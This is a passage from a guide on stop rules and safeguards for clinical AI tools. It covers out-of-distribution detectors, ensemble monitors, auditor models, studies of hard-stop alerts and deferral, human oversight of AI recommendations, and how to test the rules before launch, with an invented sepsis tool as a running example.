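An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the record from them. Developers train it on the same patients as the prediction model, so it becomes good at rebuilding records like theirs. The unusualness score is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real and rebuilt values.

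Suppose a simple autoencoder compresses the two blood test results into their average. It turns (2, 2) into 2 and rebuilds it as (2, 2), with a squared error of 0. It turns (2, −2) into 0 and rebuilds it as (0, 0), with a squared error of 8. But it rebuilds (10, 10) perfectly, although both values are ten standard deviations above the mean. Real autoencoders are more complex but can also miss extreme values in this way, so a hospital should run range checks as well.

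Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, tested autoencoders on 44,837 intensive care patients from three Dutch hospitals. The hospitals use a commercial tool that predicts whether a patient will return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving it. The team trained a prediction model and an autoencoder on each hospital's data separately, and another pair on pooled data from two teaching hospitals, OLVG and Maasstad. They checked whether predictions were worse for more unusual patients.

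Every model performed worse on patients above the 99th percentile of unusualness. Below that, the performance of the model from the third hospital, Amsterdam University Medical Center, fell as unusualness scores rose, while the other models' performance was lower but fairly steady. These results support a limit near the 99th percentile better than a lower one. Dam and colleagues suggest that clinicians could treat a high score as a warning to be cautious or as a reason to disregard the prediction.

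The study also shows that whether a patient counts as unusual depends on which hospital's data the detector was trained on. When the OLVG and Maasstad detectors scored the same OLVG patients, the correlation between their scores was only 0.48. It rose to 0.87 when the team excluded heart surgery patients, because Maasstad does no heart surgery. A hospital that buys a model therefore needs a detector built from the model's training data. If it builds one from its own patients, the detector won't flag the hospital's typical patients, even if the model's training data included nobody like them.

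Autoencoders were also sensitive to differences in how the hospitals recorded data. Some hospitals took certain measurements more often, and two reported the same heart enzyme in different ways. A high score can therefore come from how a hospital measures and records data rather than from anything unusual about the patient.

### Counting only the differences that matter

A patient can be unusual in ways that have no bearing on the prediction. Lu and Ishwaran designed a detector called OutPro to ignore those differences. It works as follows:

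1. It trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome. Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "lactate above 3 and age under 60".
2. It removes one condition at a time from these rules. If the outcomes of the matching patients change, the variable matters and OutPro keeps it.
3. For a new patient, it finds the training patients whom the forest's rules group most closely with that patient.
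4. The score is the average distance to those training patients, using only the variables it kept.

Lu and Ishwaran compared OutPro with other detectors on 61 data sets, to which they added artificial anomalies. OutPro ranked highest when the anomalies broke the relationships between variables or went beyond the training range, but older methods ranked higher when the anomalies only distorted the extremes of single variables. The anomalies affected only the most predictive variables, which favours a detector that concentrates on them. Even so, Lu and Ishwaran conclude that no detector is best in all cases.

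In a neural network, the information relevant to detecting unfamiliar patients is in the internal layers. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) built a detector of unfamiliar samples for a classifier that identifies tumours from DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA. They trained the classifier on 65 classes of sarcoma (cancers of bone and soft tissue) and related samples, and took 500 numbers from an internal layer for each sample. For each class, they calculated the main direction in which these numbers pointed. The detector gave a high score to any new sample that did not line up with any of the 65 directions.

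The team used brain tumours as the unfamiliar samples, and the detector distinguished them from familiar ones with an AUC of 0.976. Of the other four methods, a nearest-neighbour distance did almost as well (0.974). Plain Mahalanobis distance did clearly worse, though the paper gives its AUC as 0.61 in one place and 0.91 in another.

A further test used 33 tumour samples from clinical practice that were outside the training data and had been mislabelled by a working classifier. Its confidence was above 90% for 14 of them, enough to pass the clinical threshold. The new detector separated the 33 samples from familiar sarcomas about as well as it had separated the brain tumours.

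There is a strong case for stopping the output when a tumour isn't one of the 65 types the classifier can identify, because any answer it gives will be wrong. But the detector needs access to the classifier's internal layers, which suppliers of commercial tools rarely provide.

### Asking several models

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. Each model receives the same patient's data, and how much their answers differ is used as a score of how unfamiliar the patient is. Training pushes the models towards similar answers for familiar patients. Developers hope the answers will diverge for unfamiliar ones, but this is not guaranteed.

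Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, tested whether an ensemble of eight models that predicted death in intensive care could detect corrupted patient records. They replaced some entries with random numbers or with entries from other patients. They set a limit on uncertainty so strict that 30% of ordinary patients exceeded it. The ensemble missed only 1.6% of the records with random numbers, but 33.7% of those mixed with other patients' data. Another method, whose uncertainty is designed to grow with distance from the training examples, missed 22.3%.

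Mixed records are a realistic danger, and this ensemble would have missed a third of them while flagging nearly a third of ordinary patients. Some of the mixed records contained only a few foreign entries, so they may have been close to ordinary.

An ensemble can also monitor a commercial tool from outside. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model, which checks software that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The team trained five submodels on 18,370 public scans. For each new scan, they counted how many of the five gave the same yes-or-no answer as the commercial tool, an FDA-cleared product whose workings they couldn't see.

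| Results for 2,919 head CT scans | Tool correct | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five submodels agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The tool was wrong on 35% of the scans where at least one submodel disagreed, compared with 9% where all five agreed. All five submodels agreed with 138 of the tool's 592 errors, so checking for disagreement missed 23% of them. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* puts the undetected errors at 4% of cases, which is their share of all scans.

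The paper's counts imply that 117 of those 138 errors were missed haemorrhages, mostly very small bleeds that were hard for both the tool and the submodels to detect. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence. A hospital could avoid this by showing only the disagreements and never presenting agreement as a reason to trust the tool.

The flags' usefulness also depended on how common haemorrhage was. The team set the monitor to flag a "haemorrhage" result if at most two submodels agreed with it, and a "no haemorrhage" result only if none did. They assumed that radiologists would read every flagged scan correctly. When 5% of patients had a haemorrhage, the flags improved the accuracy of "haemorrhage" results by 38% in relative terms, with a false alarm rate of 0.14%. The accuracy of "no haemorrhage" results improved by only 0.41%, because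 nearly all of them were already correct, and the false alarm rate was 1.4%.

A hospital would need a new set of labelled scans and submodels for each task. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that the monitor also performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups.

### Predicting the model's errors

The most direct approach is to train a second model, called an auditor, to predict when the first one is wrong. The auditor learns from past cases labelled by whether the first model made an error. When the predicted risk of error is high, the software hides the first model's output.

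Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tried this on emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. The two tasks were to predict at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and at discharge which would return within 30 days. The team tested three auditors, two that predicted errors and one that predicted uncertainty.

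The researchers simulated clinicians' responses to the model instead of recruiting clinicians, and took the original decisions from the records. The simulated clinicians accepted a prediction only if it was more serious than their own assessment. They always accepted such predictions for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had many chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted them 20% of the time for everyone else.

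| AUC | Model alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians shown every prediction | Clinicians with an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

At discharge, where the clinicians were better than the model, hiding some of its predictions prevented most or all of the harm it did to their decisions. At triage, where the model was better, hiding predictions lost much of its benefit. The loss was larger when the researchers substituted an artificial model that was right 95% of the time. Showing all its predictions raised the Vanderbilt triage AUC to 0.941, but with an auditor the AUC was between 0.772 and 0.842. At the bottom of that range, the clinicians did no better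 than without any model.

A hospital should therefore compare the tool with its own clinicians before letting an auditor hide anything. The auditors' training in this study also had a weakness, because they learned from the first model's errors on its own training data, where a model usually makes fewer errors than on new patients.

One of the auditors used the first model's probability as an input. Such an auditor is not strictly a stop rule, because high confidence in a wrong answer could help that answer pass the audit.

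### Groups that detectors miss

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) provides the most serious evidence against detectors. The researchers trained several kinds of model on two large US databases to predict death in intensive care, then tested whether the models' uncertainty could identify unfamiliar patients.

The first test multiplied one randomly chosen variable by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. For most of the models, including ordinary ensembles, uncertainty fell as the values became more extreme. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks extrapolate confidently in this way. Two types of model did not follow this trend, but one of them was much worse at predicting death. An autoencoder and a related statistical method, neither of which relies on the prediction model's uncertainty, did better.

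Ulmer and colleagues then removed whole groups from the training data, such as patients with epilepsy, patients with thyroid disorders or emergency admissions, and tested whether the methods could recognise them as new. No method reliably recognised any group except newborns, whose data differed most from everyone else's. The autoencoder did less badly than the other methods.

Failing to detect a group is harmful only if the model predicts badly for it. A patient with a thyroid disorder may have similar readings to other patients, and the model may predict their risk just as well. But the result means that a hospital can't rely on a detector to enforce the limits on a tool's label, so if a tool is not for pregnant patients, the hospital needs a rule about pregnancy.

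*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) reports better results with a normalising flow, a newer type of detector that estimates how common each combination of values is. In an Amsterdam intensive care unit, the detector recognised COVID-19 patients with an AUC above 0.9 and patients on drugs such as vasopressors with an AUC of up to 0.98. The familiar patients were all on their last day in intensive care, so patients who still needed those drugs probably differed from them in many ways.

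Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend choosing a detector by testing it on groups a hospital can define in advance, such as patients who were ineligible for the training data and patients with a particular disease whom the developers deliberately left out of it. They also advise against using a model's own uncertainty as the detector, for the reasons Ulmer and colleagues found.

### Unusual patients and wrong predictions

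A detector measures how unusual a patient's inputs are, which is only indirectly related to whether the prediction is wrong. A patient with a lactate of 9 mmol/L and a mean arterial pressure of 45 mmHg is rare, but the sepsis tool may be right to recommend urgent treatment. The sickest patients often have the rarest combinations of results, so a strict detector could block the tool's advice for those who need it most. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn of a similar problem when one outcome is uncommon. The training data then contain few patients with that outcome, and the detector may flag new ones by mistake.

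A model can also make bad predictions for patients like those it learned from. Heart surgery patients made up about half of intensive care admissions at both OLVG and Amsterdam University Medical Center. Yet Dam and colleagues found that the OLVG model predicted an average risk of 8.5% for Amsterdam's heart surgery patients, while the true rate was 2.2%. Differences in surgical technique and discharge practice may explain part of the gap.

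Lu and Ishwaran point out that a detector that uses only the inputs cannot find a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. For example, a new treatment might halve the death rate from pneumonia while patients still arrive with the same symptoms and test results. These patients would look ordinary to the detector, but a model trained before the change would overestimate their risk of death. A hospital can discover this only by tracking patients' outcomes.

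Detectors can also become out of date. If the laboratory buys a new analyser, many ordinary patients may exceed the limit. If the supplier retrains the prediction model, the old detector will compare patients with the wrong training data. Brown and colleagues warn that an auditor that nobody updates can likewise miss new errors. Like any other stop rule, a detector needs an owner and a review date, and the owner should also review it whenever the prediction model changes.

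### When to stop and when to flag

A detector should stop the output when the data are probably wrong, as with the patient whose blood tests were (2, −2). Someone can then check the record and run the software again if the values are right. The detector should also stop the output when none of the tool's possible answers is correct, as when a patient's tumour type is missing from a classifier's list.

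For other unusual patients, whether to stop a recommendation depends on how often the tool is wrong above the limit. The invented sepsis tool makes 10,000 recommendations a month, so a limit at the 99th percentile would flag about 100. Suppose 10 of those 100 are hazardous, five times the usual share. Stopping all 100 would cause nine false stops for each hazard caught, compared with three for the hospital's other rules. If 50 were hazardous, stopping all 100 would cause only one false stop for each hazard caught and would be much easier to justify. The hospital also needs evidence that clinicians do better without the tool for these patients, as they did in Brown and colleagues' discharge task.

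Until the hospital has that evidence, a high autoencoder score or disagreement within the ensemble should only flag the output. The clinician still sees the recommendation, with a warning that the training data included few patients like this one. The warning should name the variables that raised the score, so that the clinician can check whether their values are errors or real features of the illness. Low scores should produce no message, because they don't show that the prediction is right.

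A flag works only if a clinician reads it before anyone acts on the output. The clinics that use IDx-DR may have no eye specialist, and an AI system that renews prescriptions by itself may have no doctor checking each renewal. In those settings, the system has to withhold the output and send the case to a clinician whenever the score is above the limit.

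## What happens to the patient after a stop

After a stop, staff still have to decide how to care for the patient. They may choose something better than the rejected recommendation, or they may do nothing because they are waiting for a colleague or assume the tool found nothing wrong. A stop is therefore itself an intervention, with side effects that depend on its design. The clearest example of these side effects comes from a drug-safety alert that did not involve AI.

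### A hard stop that delayed treatment

Patients who take the anticoagulant warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At two Philadelphia hospitals, pharmacists used to phone any clinician who ordered both. In 2006, the epidemiologist Brian Strom and colleagues began a randomised trial of a stronger measure, described in HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*. A pop-up window blocked the order unless the clinician phoned the pharmacist or recorded that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems.

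The trial randomised 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or the usual phone call. Clinicians responded as desired, by not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group (111 of 194) and 13.5% in the other group (20 of 148).

The trial ended early, after about six months, because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, the delays lasted up to three days, and Strom thought the clinicians had probably become distracted and never phoned the pharmacist. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that none of the four came to harm.

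The trial's measure of success could not have revealed this problem, because a doctor who was called away and forgot about the order counted as a success, just like one who switched to a safer antibiotic. The researchers found the delays only because the university's ethics board had asked them to monitor patients too. The board had originally objected to the trial because it thought the hard stop would so obviously help that withholding it from half the clinicians might be unethical.

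In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital argued that the antibiotic delays were more dangerous than the interaction. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the best drug for some serious infections, and doctors can sometimes justify giving it with warfarin. About 300 patients a year at the Philadelphia hospitals received both drugs. The alert had enforced a relative contraindication almost as strictly as an absolute one. Strom recommended keeping hard stops for situations with no alternative, such as an order for the acne drug isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, for a pregnant patient.

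Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2%. If stops on the invented sepsis tool delayed treatment at that rate, its 600 stops a month would leave about 12 patients waiting, some of them with an illness that can kill within hours.

The alert's design made such delays likely because treatment depended on a busy clinician remembering to make a call. In the older system, which the hospitals went back to after the trial, the pharmacist made the call. A hospital could combine the two systems by blocking the order and having the software page the pharmacist.

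Other studies of hard stops are more encouraging, though few measured harm. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a 2018 review of 32 articles by researchers at Yale. Hard stops improved the delivery of care in 11 of the 15 studies that measured it, and patients' health in half of the studies that measured health. Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, which let a clinician continue after giving a reason. Hard stops worked better in three and equally well in the fourth, which concerned reminders to renew orders for restraining patients. No study compared how often hard and soft stops led to adverse events, so the review can't show which is safer.

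The Yale team also found that staff sometimes worked around hard stops. In one study, clinicians avoided a chemotherapy template because it contained a hard stop. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to avoid triggering the alert. Workarounds are a particular danger for stop rules that depend on the patient's record. If an empty allergy list stops the sepsis tool, a hurried nurse can lift the stop by recording "no known allergies" without asking the patient. Every later check that uses the list will then rely on an unverified entry. *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), from the US medication-safety organisation ISMP, recommends involving physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops to make workarounds less likely.

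*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) is a broader review of 69 studies of prescribing alerts, most of which interrupted the clinician. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of the studies. Only 11 studies reported what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit. Drug-allergy alerts improved prescribing in all four studies where their effect could be separated from that of other alerts, which lends some support to the sepsis tool's anaphylaxis rule. But most of the 69 studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria.

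### A withheld prediction can look like "no disease"

Withholding a prediction seems safer than blocking an order, because the clinician can still treat the patient. Researchers often assume that clinicians who don't see a prediction decide just as they would without AI. The simulation of auditor models described earlier relied on that assumption.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested selective prediction on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Each clinician read nine written cases, based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, and chose treatments. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none of them. The correct treatments were antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

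The clinicians treated three patients without AI, then six with it. For half of those six, the AI had made at least one potentially harmful prediction. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. For the other group, the software replaced the potentially harmful predictions with the message "the model defers to you". To imitate an imperfect system, the researchers also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of all those withheld.

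| Treatment decisions | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The fall in accuracy from 62% to 50% directly measures automation bias. Withholding the wrong predictions prevented almost all of the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw them. They missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did without AI. This increase was statistically significant, although the difference in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) was not. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure.

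When the AI defers on a disease, clinicians may overlook it. They may take the missing prediction as a sign that the patient doesn't have the disease, and they may give more weight to whatever is on the screen. For example, if the software rates heart failure as likely and defers on pneumonia, a clinician may prescribe a diuretic and give pneumonia little thought.

Before starting, clinicians had to confirm that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but this did not prevent the problem. Withholding predictions raised the share of missed treatments by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, compared with 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools may explain the difference, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older clinicians.

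The study used written cases, and clinicians treating real patients may feel more pressure to get the answer right. All participants also went through the cases without AI first, so tiredness or the order of the cases could explain part of the difference. Even so, a hospital should not assume that withholding an output has no effect.

A message such as "The model defers to you" leaves the clinician to guess the reason. A stop rule always has a known reason, which the message can include. For an old lactate result, the sepsis tool might display: "No sepsis score. The last lactate is 10 hours old. Sepsis has not been ruled out. Assess the patient and decide whether to repeat the test." This wording makes it clear that the tool stopped because of a problem with the data, not because of a judgement about the patient, and it tells the clinician what to do next.

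The rest of the display should agree with the message. If the ward's patient list is sorted by sepsis score, patients with no score after a stop may drop to the bottom, among the lowest-risk patients. The software should list these patients separately and never show their scores as zero. Jabbour and colleagues tested only one message, so a hospital would have to test its own wording on its staff and check whether they still treat the patients who need it.

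### Whether clinicians could do without the rules

Since stops have side effects, a hospital might prefer to show every recommendation and rely on clinicians to reject the bad ones. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how well doctors do this in a simulated intensive care unit in London. Thirty-eight physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis. A mannequin played each patient, a researcher acted as the nurse, and the physicians had a monitor and a paper chart. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor, then saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written all the recommendations, and each physician saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones.

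The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases where the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion, assuming the colleague would have rejected the advice.

At these rates, clinicians using the invented sepsis tool would reject 166 of its 200 hazardous recommendations each month, slightly more than the 150 its rules catch. They would also reject about 2,840 safe ones, or 17 for each hazard caught, while the rules reject three. A clinician's unnecessary rejection probably does less harm than a rule's, because the clinician already has another plan. Some of the rejections in the simulation may have been reasonable disagreements, since the physicians chose widely different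 doses for the same patient.

The figure on a real ward would probably be lower than 83%. The unsafe recommendations were extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the result. Doctors might miss a dose that was only moderately wrong. The physicians also had no time pressure and no other patients to look after.

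A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, compared with one in 50 for the sepsis tool. The difference matters because people find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI model is nearly always right, and that time pressure and heavy workloads make automation bias more likely.

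A hospital that relies on second opinions as a safeguard would need senior doctors available at all hours to answer many questions, because the physicians asked for a second opinion after 57% of the unsafe recommendations and also after 36% of the safe ones. Colleagues can also make matters worse. When the nurse followed a script to argue for an unsafe recommendation, two of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it.

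The study also casts doubt on explanations as a safeguard. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. These physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but they gave no more attention to its explanations and did not go back to the chart or monitor to find out what was wrong.

Physicians in the simulation faced no consequences for rejecting advice, but in a clinic they usually do. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's output could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor rejects it, they have to reassure the patient and document why there will be no biopsy, and they may be liable for delaying cancer treatment if the tool turns out to be right. The paper argues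 that making clinicians the final check shifts responsibility for safety from developers to people who are already short of time.

In *Who's really in the loop?* (The Lancet, 2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues make a similar argument and call much of this oversight symbolic. According to a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, clinicians can oversee a system effectively only if they have knowledge of it, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. The physicians in London had most of these. A doctor covering several wards at night may have the authority but not the time.

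These articles are arguments and do not measure how often clinicians miss errors. But they identify common conditions that the simulation left out. Stop rules are most useful for hazards that software can check reliably and a busy person can overlook, such as an allergy recorded years ago. They also spare clinicians from having to justify rejecting dangerous advice. Clinicians are still the better safeguard against errors that only someone at the bedside can see.

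### Frequent stops in eye clinics

If a tool stops often, its fallback becomes part of routine care. Retinal screening shows how much the fallback can burden patients, because the software rejects every photograph it classifies as too poor to read.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on a study of Google's eye-screening software in 11 clinics in Thailand. Previously, nurses usually emailed photographs to an eye specialist and waited one to two weeks for an answer. The software could answer during the visit, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

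Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. An edited photograph that passes the quality check could be more dangerous than a rejected one if the editing hides signs of disease.

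The team improved the outcome by changing only what happened after an image was rejected. In the Google post *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that specialists began to review the rejected images and the patients' medical records before deciding who needed to travel. Beede reports that this reduced unnecessary journeys, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures.

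This fallback needs specialists. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. Specialists reviewed every image as a safety measure, and 31.5% of the patients were referred for retinal disease, poor vision or an unreadable image. A comment on that study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), points out that poorer countries may lack the specialist care that the software refers patients to.

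Stops are also frequent in wealthy areas. In *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Dow, Khan and colleagues studied IDx-DR at seven Stanford-affiliated clinics near San Francisco. IDx-DR is an autonomous screener whose label limits it to patients with no earlier diagnosis. It gave no disease result in 446 of 1,222 screenings (36.5%), compared with about 4% in the trial that led to its authorisation. If one of a patient's four photographs was too poor, the software rejected all four, and staff could retake them up to four times. Staff in the authorisation trial used eye drops to widen patients' pupils when the first photographs failed, but the Stanford clinics did not.

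The clinics referred every patient without a result to an eye specialist. The software detected disease in about 147 patients, so stops caused about three times as many referrals as detected disease did. Patients later examined at Stanford's eye institute waited a median of 53 days.

Dow and colleagues then had retina specialists look at the sets of photographs that the software had rejected. The specialists could interpret nearly nine in ten of them, which raised the share of screenings with a usable result from 63.5% to 95.6%. Most of those patients might not have needed a referral.

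But specialists may still reach a wrong answer from a photograph they are willing to interpret. In photographs that the software had accepted, they found disease in only 69.5% of the patients who had it confirmed by an in-person examination, while the software found it in 95.5%. Both estimates come from small groups of patients, and specialists may do worse on rejected photographs. Remote review saves patients a journey and a long wait, but it probably misses some disease that an in-person examination would find.

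Fixing the input first may be a better fallback. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes a US institution that also used IDx-DR in primary care. When the first photographs were unusable, staff gave the patient eye drops, took new photographs and ran the software again. People also reviewed the images as a further safeguard. Retaking the photographs first gives the software another chance to produce a result and saves specialists' time for patients who still have none.

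### What to settle for each rule

To fill in the rule template's action and override fields, a hospital must decide what the message will say, who will receive it, how long that person has to respond, what care the patient will receive in the meantime, and who, if anyone, can override the stop. The sepsis tool's rules already name who can override them, so the table gives the other four choices for two of those rules, with invented time limits.

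| | Missing or stale lactate | Recorded anaphylaxis to the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Message | No sepsis score because there is no recent lactate; sepsis has not been ruled out | Past anaphylaxis to this type of drug; the sepsis score still applies; choose from the allergy-safe list |
| Recipient | The patient's nurse | The doctor and the on-call pharmacist |
| Time limit | 15 minutes, then the software pages the doctor | 10 minutes, then the software pages the senior doctor on call |
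| Fallback | The hospital's usual sepsis assessment, without the tool | A prepared antibiotic order that contains no related drug |

The software should send the message itself, so that a distracted clinician can't interrupt the process, as happened in Philadelphia. Even after someone opens the message, the stop should remain open and keep escalating until someone has treated the patient or recorded a decision not to.

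A slow override does little harm if another treatment would work nearly as well, but if the blocked drug may be the only good one, a clinician needs a quick way to get it at any hour. Reasons for an override that the hospital can predict belong among the rule's exceptions, as Pneumocystis pneumonia did in Philadelphia.

For example, a patient's blood pressure is falling on a general ward at two in the morning. The sepsis tool gives a score of 97% and recommends a penicillin, but the patient once had an anaphylactic reaction to amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The hospital aims to give the first dose of antibiotics within an hour.

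1. **02:00.** The software withholds the drug recommendation and blocks orders for penicillins. It leaves the score on the screen and pages the ward doctor and the on-call pharmacist.
2. **02:05.** The doctor reads the message, examines the patient and agrees that sepsis is likely.
3. **02:10.** The pharmacist is dealing with another emergency and has not answered, so the software pages the senior doctor. The ward doctor does not have to wait for either of them, because the prepared order needs no extra approval.
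4. **02:15.** The doctor places the prepared order, and the software checks the new drugs against the allergy list.
5. **02:35.** The nurse gives the first dose from the ward's own stock, and the stop closes.

If phoning the pharmacist had been the only option, the patient would still have been waiting at 02:10. The plan also depends on factors unrelated to software, such as whether the ward stocks the alternative antibiotics overnight.

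The case would be harder if the patient had an infection that only a penicillin could treat well. The rule lets an allergy specialist and a pharmacist override the stop, but few hospitals have an allergy specialist on call at night. The hospital therefore has to name a deputy for nights and weekends, such as the senior intensive care doctor, who could supervise the first dose with treatment for anaphylaxis ready at the bedside.

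## Testing stop rules before launch

The anaphylaxis stop in that example works only if the software reads the allergy list correctly, recognises that amoxicillin is related to the recommended drug, and pages the right people. Any of these steps could fail unnoticed, because a broken rule looks the same as a rule with nothing to catch. A hospital can look for such failures with five tests, each of which brings the rules closer to real patients:

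1. Unit tests of each rule's logic
2. Replay on past records
3. Deliberately corrupted inputs
4. A silent trial on live data
5. A limited launch

### Unit tests

A unit test gives a rule an invented patient and compares the software's answer with the correct answer. The most useful patients are borderline cases. The sepsis tool's lactate rule requires a sample from the last six hours, so a tester would try samples drawn 5 hours 59 minutes, exactly 6 hours, and 6 hours 1 minute ago. Another test would use a sample drawn just before the clocks go back, which can look an hour more recent than it is. For the age rule, the tester would include a patient who turns 18 today and one with a placeholder date of birth.

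Rules with exceptions need more tests. If the condition and the exception each have three possible answers, there are nine combinations to test, and the software should stop the output in four of them.

Unit tests take seconds, so the hospital can repeat them after every software change. They show that the code matches the written rule, but not that the rule is sensible or that real records look like the invented ones in the tests. A clinician should set the expected answers, because a programmer who has misread the rule will put the same mistake into the test.

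### Replay on past records

A replay runs the tool and its stop rules on past patients' records, such as last year's, as if those patients were in hospital now. It shows how often each rule would have fired and for which patients, and can reveal a badly chosen threshold before it affects anyone.

Old records also contain facts learned after the recommendation. Suppose a patient reacted to penicillin in March and a nurse added the allergy to the patient's list the next day. A replay that uses today's list would credit the rule with preventing that reaction, so the replay must use only entries made before the recommendation. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* reports a similar mistake in the study's own software, which at one stage used data from after the time of the prediction.

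A replay works best with a log of exactly what the tool received. Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, kept such logs for models that predicted delirium, sepsis and kidney injury in three German hospitals. The average AUC at discharge was 0.942 on live data and 0.948 on older records, so testing on the older records had given a good estimate of live performance. But when the team ran each hospital's logged data through models trained at the other hospitals, the average fell to 0.863. These results concern models, not stop rules, but they give a hospital good reason to replay its own records instead of relying on a supplier's results from elsewhere.

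### Deliberately corrupted inputs

For the next test, the hospital takes intact records, damages each one in a known way and checks whether the right rule fires. The tester already knows what is wrong with each record, so nobody has to judge whether a stop was correct. The table shows how the sepsis tool's five rules would respond.

| Damage to a sound record | Response of the five rules |
|---|---|
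| Lactate of 2 mmol/L arrives as 18, with no unit | Units rule stops the output |
| Lactate of 2 mmol/L arrives as 18, labelled mmol/L | None |
| Lactate result is missing | Lactate rule stops the output |
| Lactate result arrives eight hours after the nurse drew the blood | Lactate rule stops the output |
| Allergy list is unavailable | Anaphylaxis rule withholds the drug recommendation |
| Two patients' blood results are swapped | None |

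The test reveals two gaps. The hospital could catch the wrong label by comparing each lactate result with the patient's previous one and querying any very large jump. The software could catch swapped results by checking the patient's identity number on every incoming message, but this check would miss a tube mislabelled at the bedside, because the numbers would match.

Testers should also compare the values that reach the model with those in the original record, because software can process bad data without reporting a fault. In the intensive care study, no error message appeared when two laboratory variables came from the wrong source fields, or when a mismatch in how the software filled in missing values changed the AUC by 0.13 in one database.

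Corrupted inputs show what happens when data go wrong, but not how often they go wrong on the wards.

### A silent trial on live data

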